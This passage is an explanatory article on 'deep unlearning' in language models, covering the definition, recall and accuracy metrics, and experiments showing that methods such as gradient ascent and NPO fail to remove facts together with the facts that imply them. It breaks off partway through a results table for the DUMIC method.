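# Deep unlearning: removing a fact from a language model together with the facts that imply it

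## What is deep unlearning, and how is it measured?

Deep unlearning is a standard for removing knowledge from large language models. A model meets the standard for a given fact only if nobody can work out that fact from the other facts the model retains. Wu, Yadav and colleagues proposed the standard in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (October 2024), arguing that earlier work had mostly dealt with the unwanted fact in isolation.

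Unlearning in general means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) reports that the rising cost of training rules out answering deletion requests by retraining the model without the unwanted text. Unlearning methods instead usually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. One common method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text. The difficulty is removing the chosen knowledge without damaging everything else the model knows.

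*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 180 papers, lists memorised personal data, copyrighted material and knowledge that could help someone do harm as things a model may need to unlearn. There is also a legal reason to remove personal data, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, under certain conditions, the right to make organisations erase data about them (the "right to be forgotten"). *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds reducing bias as another use of unlearning, and describes existing methods as brittle.

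A privacy request typically concerns data, so some earlier work aims for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular person's records. Deep unlearning concerns facts, and a model can meet the data-based goal without unlearning the fact. Suppose one document names a woman's child, a second names her husband, and a third names the child's father. A model retrained without the first document would fully meet the data-based goal, but it would still contain enough information to identify the child.

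### Facts that imply other facts

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented family. The fact to remove is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". After unlearning, the model no longer answers correctly when asked about Camila's child, but it still outputs that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone who extracts both of those facts can deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child.

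The inference is only probable, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. The framework treats its rules as if they had no exceptions.

In this framework, a fact is a triple of two objects and a relation. For example, (Camila, child, Wyatt) means "Camila's child is Wyatt". The knowledge base, K, is the set of all facts the model knows before unlearning. Experimenters test whether the model knows a fact by asking it a question. For (Reid Perry, father, Richard Perry), they ask who Richard Perry is to Reid Perry, and the correct answer is "Father".

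A rule is a general statement that some facts together imply another fact. The rule at work in the Camila example is:

(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) imply (X, child, Y)

X, Y and Z are placeholders. When X is Camila, Y is Wyatt and Z is Xavier, the two facts on the left together imply the target fact, meaning the fact that someone wants to remove. The facts used to deduce the target fact are called its supporting facts.

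Deductions can also chain, since the conclusion of one rule may be a premise of another. The *deductive closure* of a set of facts consists of those facts plus everything that follows from them under the rules, in any number of steps. To compute it, one applies the rules to the facts, adds any new conclusions, and repeats with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing. Wu and colleagues write the closure of a knowledge base K under a set of rules R as Ω(K, R).

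The definition of deep unlearning follows directly. Let t be the target fact and let U be the set of all facts that the method removed from the model, including any that it removed by accident. The model then retains K \ U, meaning K without U. The method has deeply unlearned t if

t ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

that is, if t is not in the deductive closure of what the model still knows. If the method has removed t itself but t is still in that closure, the unlearning is only superficial.

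This definition does not depend on whether the model can carry out the deduction. A model that knows two facts about Xavier but is too weak to combine them still fails the test, because the person asking the questions can combine them. This seems right for privacy, where the worry is what an outsider can learn. The standard also does not depend on the model's reasoning ability, which would be much harder to measure.

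The definition depends heavily on the rules used for deduction. Wu and colleagues use 48, all about family relations. If the list omits a valid rule, a method can pass the test even though the target can still be deduced from facts left in the model. A false rule requires the method to block an invalid deduction. Two of the ten rules they print for "child" would make the husband or wife of someone's child that person's child as well. This may be an error in the printed table, but taken literally, these rules would make some targets look harder to unlearn than they are.

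Knowledge is also all or nothing here, so the model either knows that Xavier is Wyatt's father or does not. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) instead allows for degrees of confidence.

### Breaking every derivation

A model that has lost everything satisfies the definition of deep unlearning, so the goal must also include keeping as much other knowledge as possible. Wu and colleagues therefore define a *minimal deep unlearning set* as a set of facts whose removal achieves deep unlearning, while removing only part of it does not.

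Deep unlearning only has to remove enough supporting facts to break every derivation of the target fact. A deduction from two premises fails if either is missing, so the model can keep the fact that Camila is married to Xavier if it loses the fact of who Wyatt's father is. Other facts may imply who the father is, so unlearning must break those derivations too.

A small artificial case makes this concrete. Suppose that a model knows exactly ten facts. Five of them are unrelated to Camila's family, and the other five are:

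- t = (Camila, child, Wyatt), the target
- a = (Wyatt, father, Xavier)
- b = (Camila, husband, Xavier)
- c = (Xavier, child, Wyatt)
- d = (Xavier, wife, Camila)

The only rules are that a and b together imply t, that c implies a, and that d implies b. c and d describe the same family ties as a and b, but from Xavier's side.

Removing t alone is superficial, because a and b together still imply t. Removing t and a is not enough either, because c restores a, so a method must also remove c. Likewise, a method that removes b must also remove d. The target therefore has two minimal deep unlearning sets, {t, a, c} and {t, b, d}. Removing the first can leave Camila's marriage intact, and removing the second can leave Wyatt's parentage intact.

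Removing t, a and b deletes the target and both premises of the only rule that yields it. The removal still fails, because c implies a, d implies b, and a and b together imply t.

A set is minimal if removing all of it is enough but removing only part of it is not, so a minimal set may not be the smallest possible. For example, if d did not imply b, both {t, b} and {t, a, c} would be minimal.

### Recall and accuracy

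An unlearning method applied to a real model is unlikely to remove exactly one of these sets. It will probably miss some facts it should have removed and damage others it should have kept. Recall measures the first kind of error, and accuracy measures the second.

Let M be the collection of all minimal deep unlearning sets for the target, and let U\* stand for any one of them. The vertical bars count the facts in a set, and ∩ picks out the facts that two sets share. Recall is then

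Recall = max over all U\* in M of |U ∩ U\*| / |U\*|

The score is the highest share of any one minimal set that the method removed. Taking the maximum is fair because there are often several legitimate ways to protect a target, and a method only has to follow one of them.

Accuracy uses the minimal set that gave the highest share. It is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows:

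Accuracy = |(K \ U\*) \ U| / |K \ U\*|

A method that removes exactly one minimal set scores 1 on both recall and accuracy. Either measure alone is easy to maximize, since doing nothing gives perfect accuracy and wiping the model gives perfect recall.

In the ten-fact case, several possible removals come out as follows.

| Facts the method removes | Recall | Accuracy | Can one still deduce t? |
|---|---|---|---|
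| t | 1/3 | 1 | Yes |
| t, a, b | 2/3 | 6/7 | Yes |
| t, a, one unrelated fact | 2/3 | 6/7 | Yes |
| t, a, c | 1 | 1 | No |
| t, a, b, c, two unrelated facts | 1 | 4/7 | No |
| all ten facts | 1 | 0 | No |

Suppose unlearning removes t, a and one unrelated fact. This covers two of the three facts in {t, a, c} and only one of the three in {t, b, d}, so recall is 2/3. The model has lost one of the seven facts outside {t, a, c}, so accuracy is 6/7. The remaining facts still imply t despite these respectable-looking scores, because c gives a, and a together with b gives t.

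Removing t, a, b, c and two unrelated facts covers all of {t, a, c}, so recall is 1 and the target can't be deduced from the remaining facts. Of the seven facts outside that set, the model has lost b and the two unrelated ones, so accuracy is 4/7. Although b is a supporting fact, its loss counts as collateral damage because it didn't need to be removed once a and c were gone.

A method can have high recall and still leave the target deducible. Whenever its exact recall is below 1, the target is still deducible. If a method did protect the target, we could restore the removed facts one at a time, leaving out only those that would make the target deducible again. The facts left out would form a minimal set, and the method would have removed all of it, so its recall would be 1.

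An attacker needs only one working derivation to recover the fact, so a recall of 0.9 does not amount to 90 per cent protection. It may mean that the method needs only a few more removals to succeed. This matters in practice because Wu and colleagues set the recall threshold at 0.8 in their 2024 tests, and they report that a single target can require the removal of more than ten facts.

### Finding the best-matching set

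One can list the minimal sets by hand in the ten-fact case, but not in larger knowledge bases. A target with ten separate derivations, each from two premises that no other fact can restore, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets, one for each way of choosing a premise from every derivation. Real derivations also overlap, and the conclusion of one can be a premise of another, so the choices are not independent.

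Wu and colleagues note that finding the best-matching set can be NP-hard in general. They cite a textbook for this and do not give the argument. Nobody knows a method that solves NP-hard problems quickly on every input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A special case shows where the difficulty comes from. If an unlearning method removes only the target, it shares exactly one fact with every minimal set, so the best match is the smallest minimal set. Finding that set requires finding the smallest collection of facts that includes a premise from every derivation. This is a form of the hitting set problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

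They get around this difficulty by generating a sample of minimal sets and using the best match in the sample. The procedure for generating a set works backwards from the target fact. It starts with a removal set that contains only the target, and looks up every combination of facts from which a rule yields the target. If the removal set already contains a fact from a given combination, that derivation is already broken. Otherwise, the procedure picks one premise from the combination at random and adds it to the removal set. It then repeats these steps for each added fact, until there are no more facts to trace.

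In the ten-fact case, the procedure starts at t and finds that the only combination of facts implying it is a and b together. If it removes a, it must also remove c, because c alone implies a. Nothing implies c, so the procedure stops, having removed {t, a, c}. If it removes b instead, it ends up removing {t, b, d}.

The search covers the whole deductive closure, including facts that the model does not know but that someone could deduce, because a derivation may pass through them. At the end, the procedure drops these facts from the removal set, since a method cannot remove what the model never knew.

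Random choices can produce a removal set that is larger than necessary. Suppose that a target follows from a and b, and also from b and e, and that none of these three facts can be derived from other facts. The procedure might break the first derivation by removing a, then the second by removing b, even though removing b alone would have broken both. A second stage therefore prunes the set. It goes through the facts in random order and checks whether the model could keep each one without making the target derivable again. If so, it takes that fact out of the set. It repeats this until no more facts can be taken out. Running both stages again with new random seeds yields further minimal sets.

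Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns a minimal deep unlearning set. The core of the proof is that, after the first stage, any rule application that would restore a fact in the removal set needs at least one premise that is also in the set. The remaining facts therefore cannot imply any fact in the removal set, which includes the target. Pruning preserves this property and stops only when every fact left in the removal set is necessary.

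The proof does not show that the procedure finds every minimal set, or the one that matches best. For more than half of the facts in the authors' test set of invented families, it found 6 to 17 different minimal sets, which they take as a sign that the approximation is good. That seems plausible, but the count is hard to interpret without the total number of minimal sets, which they do not report.

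Computed recall can fall below true recall but never rise above it, because the highest share removed from any minimal set in the sample cannot exceed the highest share removed from any minimal set at all. In the ten-fact case, suppose that the sample contained only {t, b, d} and that a method removed exactly t, a and c, a perfect result because those three facts also form a minimal set. Computed recall would be 1/3, because t is the only fact in common, and accuracy would be 5/7, because a and c would count as needless losses. A computed recall of 1 therefore shows that true recall is also 1, but a lower figure may reflect either a real failure or a minimal set that the sample missed.

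This ambiguity does not matter when the only question is whether the model's remaining knowledge still implies the target. One can take the facts the model still knows, apply the rules until they produce nothing new, and check whether the target is among the resulting facts, without listing any minimal sets. Average recall cannot answer this question. An average of 0.8 across many targets could come from a method that fully protects four targets in five and leaves the fifth untouched, or from one that reaches 0.8 on each target and protects none of them. When the four researchers revised their paper in November 2025, they added a third measure, Success-DU, which, like recall, measures how effective the unlearning was.

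## Do existing unlearning methods achieve it?

Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods in 2024. None could reliably prevent even one fact from being deduced without also erasing a large share of the knowledge the model should have kept. Removing only the target fact was much easier.

### An invented population

The experiment needed many facts that imply one another, and a model known to contain them. The researchers got few usable deductions from real knowledge bases, for two reasons. They found the knowledge bases noisy and incomplete, sometimes listing one country as a second country's neighbour but not the other way round. It is also hard to word a question so that a model that knows a fact will answer correctly, and a badly worded question makes known facts look unknown.

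The original test set, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 invented people in a family network spanning four generations. It contains 400 facts about family relationships, of 11 kinds, and 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs). To keep the population realistic, the researchers made birth years fit the family tree, usually gave children their father's surname, and chose jobs that suit the period. The deduction rules cover only family relationships, so no biographical fact can help deduce a target, and losing one to unlearning is always collateral damage.

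Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned four existing models, training them further on these facts until the models had memorised them. The models were GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), Llama2-7b (about 7 billion) and Llama3-8b (about 8 billion). These models are small and old, with the newest dating from 2024, so the scores below do not measure current systems.

The researchers picked five facts about each type of family relationship as targets, 55 in all. They ran each method on one target at a time, so the experiment covers only the easiest kind of request, removing a single fact.

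### How the four methods work

*Gradient ascent* is the reversed training mentioned earlier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the loss on the target fact. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, so the number of steps determines how much knowledge the model loses.

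*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) also pushes down the probability of the target answer, but the push weakens as the answer becomes less likely. Let r be the probability that the changed model gives the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The method minimizes

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a constant, which Wu and colleagues set to 0.1. (Their paper prints the formula with a sign reversed, presumably by mistake, since that version would strengthen the fact.) At the start r is 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. Once the answer is a thousand times less likely than it was, the push has fallen to about two thirds of that strength, and at ten billion times less likely it is below a fifth. The aim is to avoid wrecking the model by pushing long after the fact has gone.

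The *task vector* method begins by making the model know the target too well. It trains a copy of the model on the target fact until the copy overfits, and then subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference is a direction in which the model learns the fact more strongly, so the method moves the original weights the opposite way:

new weights = original − α × (overfitted − original)

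A larger α means a larger move.

*Who's Harry Potter*, named after the books that its inventors tried to make a model forget, uses the same kind of overfitted copy but compares probabilities instead of weights. For each possible next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), it computes

original probability − α × max(overfitted probability − original probability, 0)

and chooses the next word using the results. Suppose the extra training raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99. With α at 10, the method subtracts 0.90 and the answer disappears. But if the extra training does not raise the probability of a word, the method subtracts nothing from it, however large α is. This matters for supporting facts, because overfitting on "Camila's child is Wyatt" need not make the model any surer about who Wyatt's father is. Wu and colleagues raised α to 100 million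 and recall still stayed low.

### The trade-off between recall and accuracy

Each method has one setting that controls its strength, either the number of steps or α. A weak setting leaves most supporting facts in place, which gives high accuracy and low recall. As the strength increases, the model loses more of the facts that imply the target, but also more of the facts that do not. Wu and colleagues ran every method at several strengths and recorded how much accuracy remained once recall had reached 0.8. The averages over the 55 targets were:

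| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures for any model. The best result was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which means that removing one fact also removed about 160 of the roughly 700 facts the model could have kept. The very low figures for Who's Harry Potter probably reflect how rarely the method reached the recall threshold, rather than severe damage to the model.

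When accuracy stayed at 0.8 or above, gradient ascent achieved a recall of 0.75 on Llama2-7b and 0.73 on Llama3-8b. NPO achieved 0.70 and 0.44 on the same models, and the task vector method achieved 0.58 and 0.48.

None of the methods met both thresholds, though gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came close. Meeting them would still not have been deep unlearning, which requires a recall of 1.

Their recall is still higher than indiscriminate damage would explain. A method that removed the target and a random fifth of all other facts would remove, on average, 28 per cent of a ten-fact minimal set. This comparison is rough because many minimal sets are smaller and recall uses the best match among several. Even so, a recall of 0.75 suggests that gradient ascent on one fact disproportionately damages related facts, including some that deep unlearning needs to remove.

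The results probably make the methods look better than they are, because Wu and colleagues seem to have picked the best strength for each target after seeing the results. Someone handling a real deletion request could not do this without a full list of the facts and rules. But Wu and colleagues tried only a few strengths, doubling the number of gradient ascent steps each time, so a better setting may lie between two that they tried.

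By contrast, gradient ascent could unlearn the target fact alone without significant loss of accuracy. It would have passed an evaluation that tested only the fact about Camila's child.

Even that success may be overstated. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues found that almost all existing methods leave information that resurfaces in a varied sample of the model's answers, even though it seems gone from the most likely answer. This is worse for deep unlearning, because a supporting fact that resurfaces can restore the target fact as well.

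### Which models and facts fared better

Gradient ascent, NPO and the task vector method all kept more accuracy on the two Llama models than on the two smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better grasp how facts are connected, which helps related facts disappear together, but they did not test this. The four models also differ in training data and design, and recall did not consistently improve with model size. With accuracy held at 0.8 or above, the task vector method achieved its best recall, 0.61, on GPT2-XL, one of the smaller models. All three methods had lower recall on Llama3-8b, the largest model, than on Llama2-7b.

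Unlearning damaged family facts much more than biographical ones. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the Llama models, they retained more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the other family facts. The researchers attribute this to the family facts being closer to the target, which is itself a family fact. That is plausible but untested. The question format may be another reason. The answer to every family question is one of 11 words, such as "Child" or "Father", so a method that makes the model less likely to answer "Child" about Camila and Wyatt may make it less likely to answer "Child" about anyone.

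The difference also shows how much accuracy depends on what the test set contains. Adding another thousand birthplaces would probably have raised every method's accuracy without making any method more precise. The 60 per cent figure is more informative for anyone who wants to remove one family relationship and keep the rest.

### The 2025 revision

In the November 2025 revision, the researchers renamed the test set Eval-DU and added real facts from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Zhong and colleagues published MQuAKE in 2023 to test whether a model taught a changed fact also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact.

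The main finding held. Existing methods still either left the target deducible or removed too many unrelated facts.

This partly answers the objection that the problem might be limited to invented families. But the MQuAKE cases involve only one step of deduction, so removing the target and one supporting fact may be enough. The invented families remain the harder test because their deductions can take several steps. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) has since built a larger benchmark from MQuAKE, with 500 questions for each of six logical structures.

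### How the training text affects unlearning

The 2024 experiment taught the models each fact as a separate question and answer. Real text rarely separates facts this way. A biography may mention someone's job, children and birthplace in one sentence. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested whether such differences affect unlearning by teaching models the same facts through different texts, then applying the same unlearning methods.

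Their main test set was an expanded Eval-DU, with 862 facts about the 100 invented people. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-4B on different versions of the text. In most conditions, they tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts at once, using gradient ascent or task vectors. To check which facts a model retained, they measured the probability that it would correctly complete a sentence whose wording was not in its training text.

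Their score summarizes the whole trade-off. As the unlearning gets stronger, they track how much of the unwanted knowledge remains and how much of the other knowledge remains, each as a share of its starting level. They plot one against the other and take the area under the curve. A score of 1 would mean that all the unwanted knowledge goes before any of the rest does, and 0.5 means that both disappear at the same rate. With gradient ascent, given one sentence for each fact to be removed, the scores were:

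| Training text | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Three wordings of the facts to remove, one of the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| One wording of the facts to remove, three of the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Three wordings of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Paragraphs about one person, removing scattered facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
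| Paragraphs about one person, removing everything about ten people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Paragraphs with a separate sentence for each fact, removing scattered facts | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Paragraphs made the biggest difference. When a model had learned a person's facts from flowing paragraphs, gradient ascent could barely separate the unwanted facts from the others. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph restored most of the lost precision on the Llama and Gemma models, and somewhat less on Qwen. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that the shared wording leads the model to link the facts as it learns them, so unlearning removes them together. They cite earlier research suggesting that a model can learn to store everything in a biography under the person's name.

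Rewording had a smaller effect. Repeating a fact in three wordings made it harder to remove, while repeating the facts to be kept usually protected them. Rewording everything helped on balance. However, the gain on Llama2-7B was at most 0.03, and there was no gain with one version of the task vector method.

Even the better scores don't reflect how sharply unlearning lowers the probability of facts that should be kept. After training on three wordings of every fact, Llama2-7B gave the correct completion an average probability of 0.68. When gradient ascent had lowered this to 0.1 for the facts to be removed, it had also fallen to 0.15 for the facts to be kept.

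None of these experiments tests whether the removed facts can still be deduced. The score rewards a method for keeping supporting facts. If "Camila's child is Wyatt" is one of the 100 facts to remove, each fact that helps to imply it has only about an 11 per cent chance of being on the list too. Supporting facts that aren't on the list count as knowledge to preserve, so a method could earn a perfect score and still leave most of its targets deducible.

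The study is still relevant to deep unlearning, because removing a minimal set means removing particular facts about several people while keeping neighbouring facts, and this failed when the facts came from ordinary paragraphs. The 2024 scores come from models that had learned each fact separately, so they may be better than the same methods would achieve on knowledge from natural text. Entanglement could also help in some cases, if a target and its supporting facts came from the same paragraph and disappeared together, but nobody has measured that here.

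### Limits of the evidence

Most of these results concern invented facts that the researchers had recently added by fine-tuning. Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the first stage of training on a huge body of text, and that knowledge may behave differently. Work listed by MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, found that when the facts came from pretraining, retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts could restore 88 per cent of the accuracy it had before unlearning. The work also suggests that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

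The side effects can be severe for pretrained knowledge too. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports an attempt to remove what a model knew about a small group of real people. Gradient ascent and NPO removed the knowledge fairly well, but most scores for the model's remaining usefulness fell from 61.38 to between 21 and 28. The test did not require blocking deductions, and it covered several people at once, so the losses are not directly comparable with those from removing a single family fact.

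Family relationships are an unusually demanding subject because almost every fact can be inferred from its counterpart on the other person's side, and siblings, aunts and uncles provide further routes to it. Kinship is also regular enough that the researchers could write down the rules for these inferences. A method might have to remove only one or two supporting facts in a subject with fewer connections. If the connections are less regular, nobody may be able to list the rules that the test depends on.

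The 2024 result is also dated because it tested older methods. *DUET* (2026) reports a newer method that removes unwanted knowledge more effectively than NPO and does less damage to the model's general abilities. Better performance on ordinary unlearning might also reduce collateral damage in a deep unlearning test, but it would not by itself raise recall. A more precise method could even lower recall, because part of gradient ascent's recall presumably comes from damage that happens to hit supporting facts. A method that removed only the target would leave those facts in place.

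The experiment's biggest limitation is that Wu and colleagues gave the methods only the target fact, without the rules or a list of supporting facts. Any supporting fact that disappeared therefore did so as a side effect. The results show that these side effects are not enough, but they leave open whether gradient ascent would succeed if someone first worked out a minimal set and then applied the method to exactly those facts. That comparison would have been informative.

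The restriction is realistic, since a person who wants a fact removed will usually name the fact and not everything that implies it. But it means that the poor scores reflect two separate difficulties, finding the supporting facts and removing them cleanly. Later methods, including the one in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), address the search by tracing the target back to the facts that support it. The paragraph experiments suggest that clean removal would remain difficult even with a perfect list of those facts.

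## Does the problem appear in real knowledge, and can the supporting facts be removed?

The problem appears in facts that models learned from ordinary training text. Removing selected supporting facts makes a target fact harder to infer, but researchers have not yet blocked every way to infer a large set of targets without damaging other knowledge.

### Evidence that falls short of proof

Wei and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) object to the fixed rules in the original deep unlearning work, although their team includes Ruihan Wu and Kamalika Chaudhuri, who worked on it. Suppose someone wants a model to forget that a certain person is a company's CEO. The model may still know that this person oversees the company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person is the CEO, but together they make it a good guess.

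They also object to treating knowledge as all or nothing. A model may hold a fact about an obscure person only weakly, and a test that ignores this can count removing that fact as a success for unlearning, even though it was barely there.

Their definition therefore replaces the deductive closure with a score. Let G be the facts that the model still holds, each with a level of confidence, and let e be the target. A judge rates how strongly G supports e, written f(G, e), and unlearning succeeds at level γ if

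f(G, e) ≤ γ

The targets come from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts based largely on Wikipedia. For each model, Wei and colleagues chose 200 facts to which the model already assigned high confidence. This avoids a weakness of the 2024 experiment, which mostly tested invented facts that the researchers had just added to the models.

After unlearning, they search the model for related facts. They start from one of the target fact's two objects, take nearby objects from YAGO3-10, and ask the model whether each possible relation holds, with Yes, No or Unknown as the possible answers. They keep the facts to which the model confidently answers Yes and repeat the search from the objects these lead to, for up to three steps. They discard any fact that is not on a route to the target fact's other object.

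They measure confidence by entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the answers. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when two answers split it evenly. A fact is kept if Yes is the most likely answer and the entropy is at most 1. For example, a fact with probabilities of 0.9 for Yes and 0.05 for each of the other two answers has an entropy of about 0.57 and is kept, while one with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has an entropy of about 1.37 and is dropped.

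Finally, OpenAI's o4-mini model is given the surviving facts, including the target itself if it has survived, and rates from 0 to 5 how well they support the target. It is instructed not to use outside knowledge. A rating of 3 or more means that one can reasonably infer the target.

The researchers compared these ratings with those of three PhD students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. In one disagreement, a student gave a 0 because they overlooked the target itself in a list of 47 facts. In another, o4-mini gave a 1 and a student gave a 4 for the fact that Mooresville, North Carolina, is in Iredell County. The student relied on a chain of three false statements from the model, including that Mecklenburg County lies in the town of Pineville, which happened to lead to the right county. The comparison shows that o4-mini judges much as people do, but it doesn't measure how often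 either would accept a plausible but wrong inference.

### How far ordinary tests overstate success

Wei and colleagues tested Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods: gradient ascent, NPO, random labels, NegGrad+ and SCRUB. Random labels trains the model on random answers, while NegGrad+ and SCRUB use additional facts to protect what the model should keep. They ran each method on all the model's weights and with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. They presented the targets as sentences and as questions, making 40 combinations in total.

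Their effectiveness score is the average proportional fall in o4-mini's rating. If the rating drops from 5 to 2, for instance, the score is 0.6. The ordinary version of the test shows o4-mini only the target and the model's confidence in it, while the full version includes the related facts. A third score gives the share of nearby facts, excluding the supporting ones, on which the model's answer did not change. Six of the 40 combinations show the range:

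| Model and method | Target alone | With related facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NPO (LoRA, questions) | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 |
| Llama, SCRUB (LoRA, sentences) | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.997 |
| Llama, SCRUB (all weights, questions) | 0.959 | 0.658 | 0.145 |
| Qwen, NegGrad+ (all weights, sentences) | 0.702 | 0.534 | 0.848 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent (LoRA, questions) | 0.474 | 0.289 | 0.929 |
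| Qwen, SCRUB (all weights, questions) | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.607 |

Including the related facts lowered the score in all 40 combinations, usually by at least 20 per cent and in more than half by over 30 per cent. These percentages can make the effect look larger than it is, because the largest come from methods whose scores were already low. The absolute drop was below 0.2 in every combination except SCRUB on all of Llama's weights with questions, where it was 0.3.

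The low scores matter more than the gap. Among the combinations that left at least 80 per cent of nearby answers unchanged, the best full score was 0.585 on Llama and 0.534 on Qwen. Combinations that scored higher damaged the models heavily, and some of the damaged models could no longer answer in the required format.

Some of the cases look more like guesswork or rewording than deduction. One model lost confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but kept the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. o4-mini inferred the target fact from these two, although the company could own a building that the firm did not design. Another model lost the fact that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers F.C. but kept the fact that he worked there.

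Unlearning appeared more successful when the researchers included only facts that the model held more confidently, so a test that ignores weakly held facts will overstate what a method has removed. Their own test may still miss some ways of deducing a removed fact, since it covers only relations between objects listed in YAGO3-10.

### Finding the chains

Wei and colleagues measured the problem but did not try to fix it. Several of them later developed DUMIC (Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts), which appeared in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* in September 2026. DUMIC selects which facts to remove and passes the list to an existing unlearning method.

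DUMIC first searches for chains of facts that link the two objects in the target fact. If the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, DUMIC prompts the model for facts about Ron and records every person or thing in the answer as a candidate link. It then uses the Jacobian lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words, to find candidates missing from the answer. For each candidate, it prompts the model to state how, if at all, the candidate is related to Ron. It repeats the process from each connected object until it reaches Ginny or the chain becomes too long.

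Many of these chains don't support the target fact. For example, two people may have attended the same school without being related. Another language model therefore checks whether the facts in each chain, taken together, support the target, and DUMIC discards the chains that fail. It also drops facts to which the original model assigns too little confidence.

DUMIC then chooses the set of facts with the lowest total model confidence that breaks every remaining chain, so it tends to remove lower-confidence facts. Finding the smallest set that breaks every derivation can be NP-hard in general, but here every derivation is a path between two points in a network, so the task becomes a minimum cut, a standard problem that computers can solve quickly.

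### A small cut

Suppose that the model holds four relevant facts, with these levels of confidence:

- Arthur is Ron's father (0.9)
- Arthur is Ginny's father (0.6)
- Molly is Ron's mother (0.8)
- Molly is Ginny's mother (0.7)

One chain runs from Ron to Ginny through Arthur, and another runs through Molly. DUMIC must take one fact from each, which gives four possible cuts:

| Facts removed | Cost |
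|---|---|
| Ron's father and Ron's mother | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| Ron's father and Ginny's mother | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 |
| Ginny's father and Ron's mother | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| Ginny's father and Ginny's mother | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 |

The minimum cut has a total weight of 1.3 and removes the facts about who Ginny's mother and father are, even though the aim was to remove only one sibling relationship. Many people would prefer the cut with a total weight of 1.4, which would leave each child with one known parent.

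But that cut would fail if the model also knew that Arthur and Molly are married, because it could then connect Ron to his father Arthur, Arthur to his wife Molly, and Molly to her daughter Ginny. Ginny also has five other brothers in the books. If the model knows that each of them is a sibling of both Ron and Ginny, there are five more chains, and DUMIC must remove at least one fact from each. Even then, a question that names Ron Weasley and Ginny Weasley suggests that they are related, because they share a surname.

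### The Harry Potter experiment

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* tests DUMIC on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base, which are much larger and newer than the models in the 2024 experiment. The researchers used other language models to extract 4,122 facts from the seven Harry Potter books, and kept those already present in each tested model. They chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains as targets.

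The experiment compared removing the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact the search found, and the targets with DUMIC's cut. For Qwen, these sets contained 100, 616 and 236 facts respectively, and the numbers for Gemma were similar. DUMIC's cut is small, probably because the targets share many supporting facts and some targets support one another.

The forgetting score measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains. A chain scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, the score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. The researchers average over the chains for each target, then over the targets. They take these chains from the extracted facts rather than from DUMIC's search, so a chain that DUMIC missed still counts against it. Each table cell gives the forgetting score, followed by the share of nearby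 answers that did not change.

| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts found | DUMIC's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.963 / 0.707 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| Qwen, SimNPO | 0.806 / 0.854 | 0.946 / 0.652 | 0.905 / 0.780 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent with retention | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.937 / 0.742 | 0.936 / 0.781 |
| Qwen, NPO with retention | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.947 / 0.613 | 0.883 / 0.891 |
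| Gemma, gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 1.000 / 0.000 | 0.690 / 0.905 |
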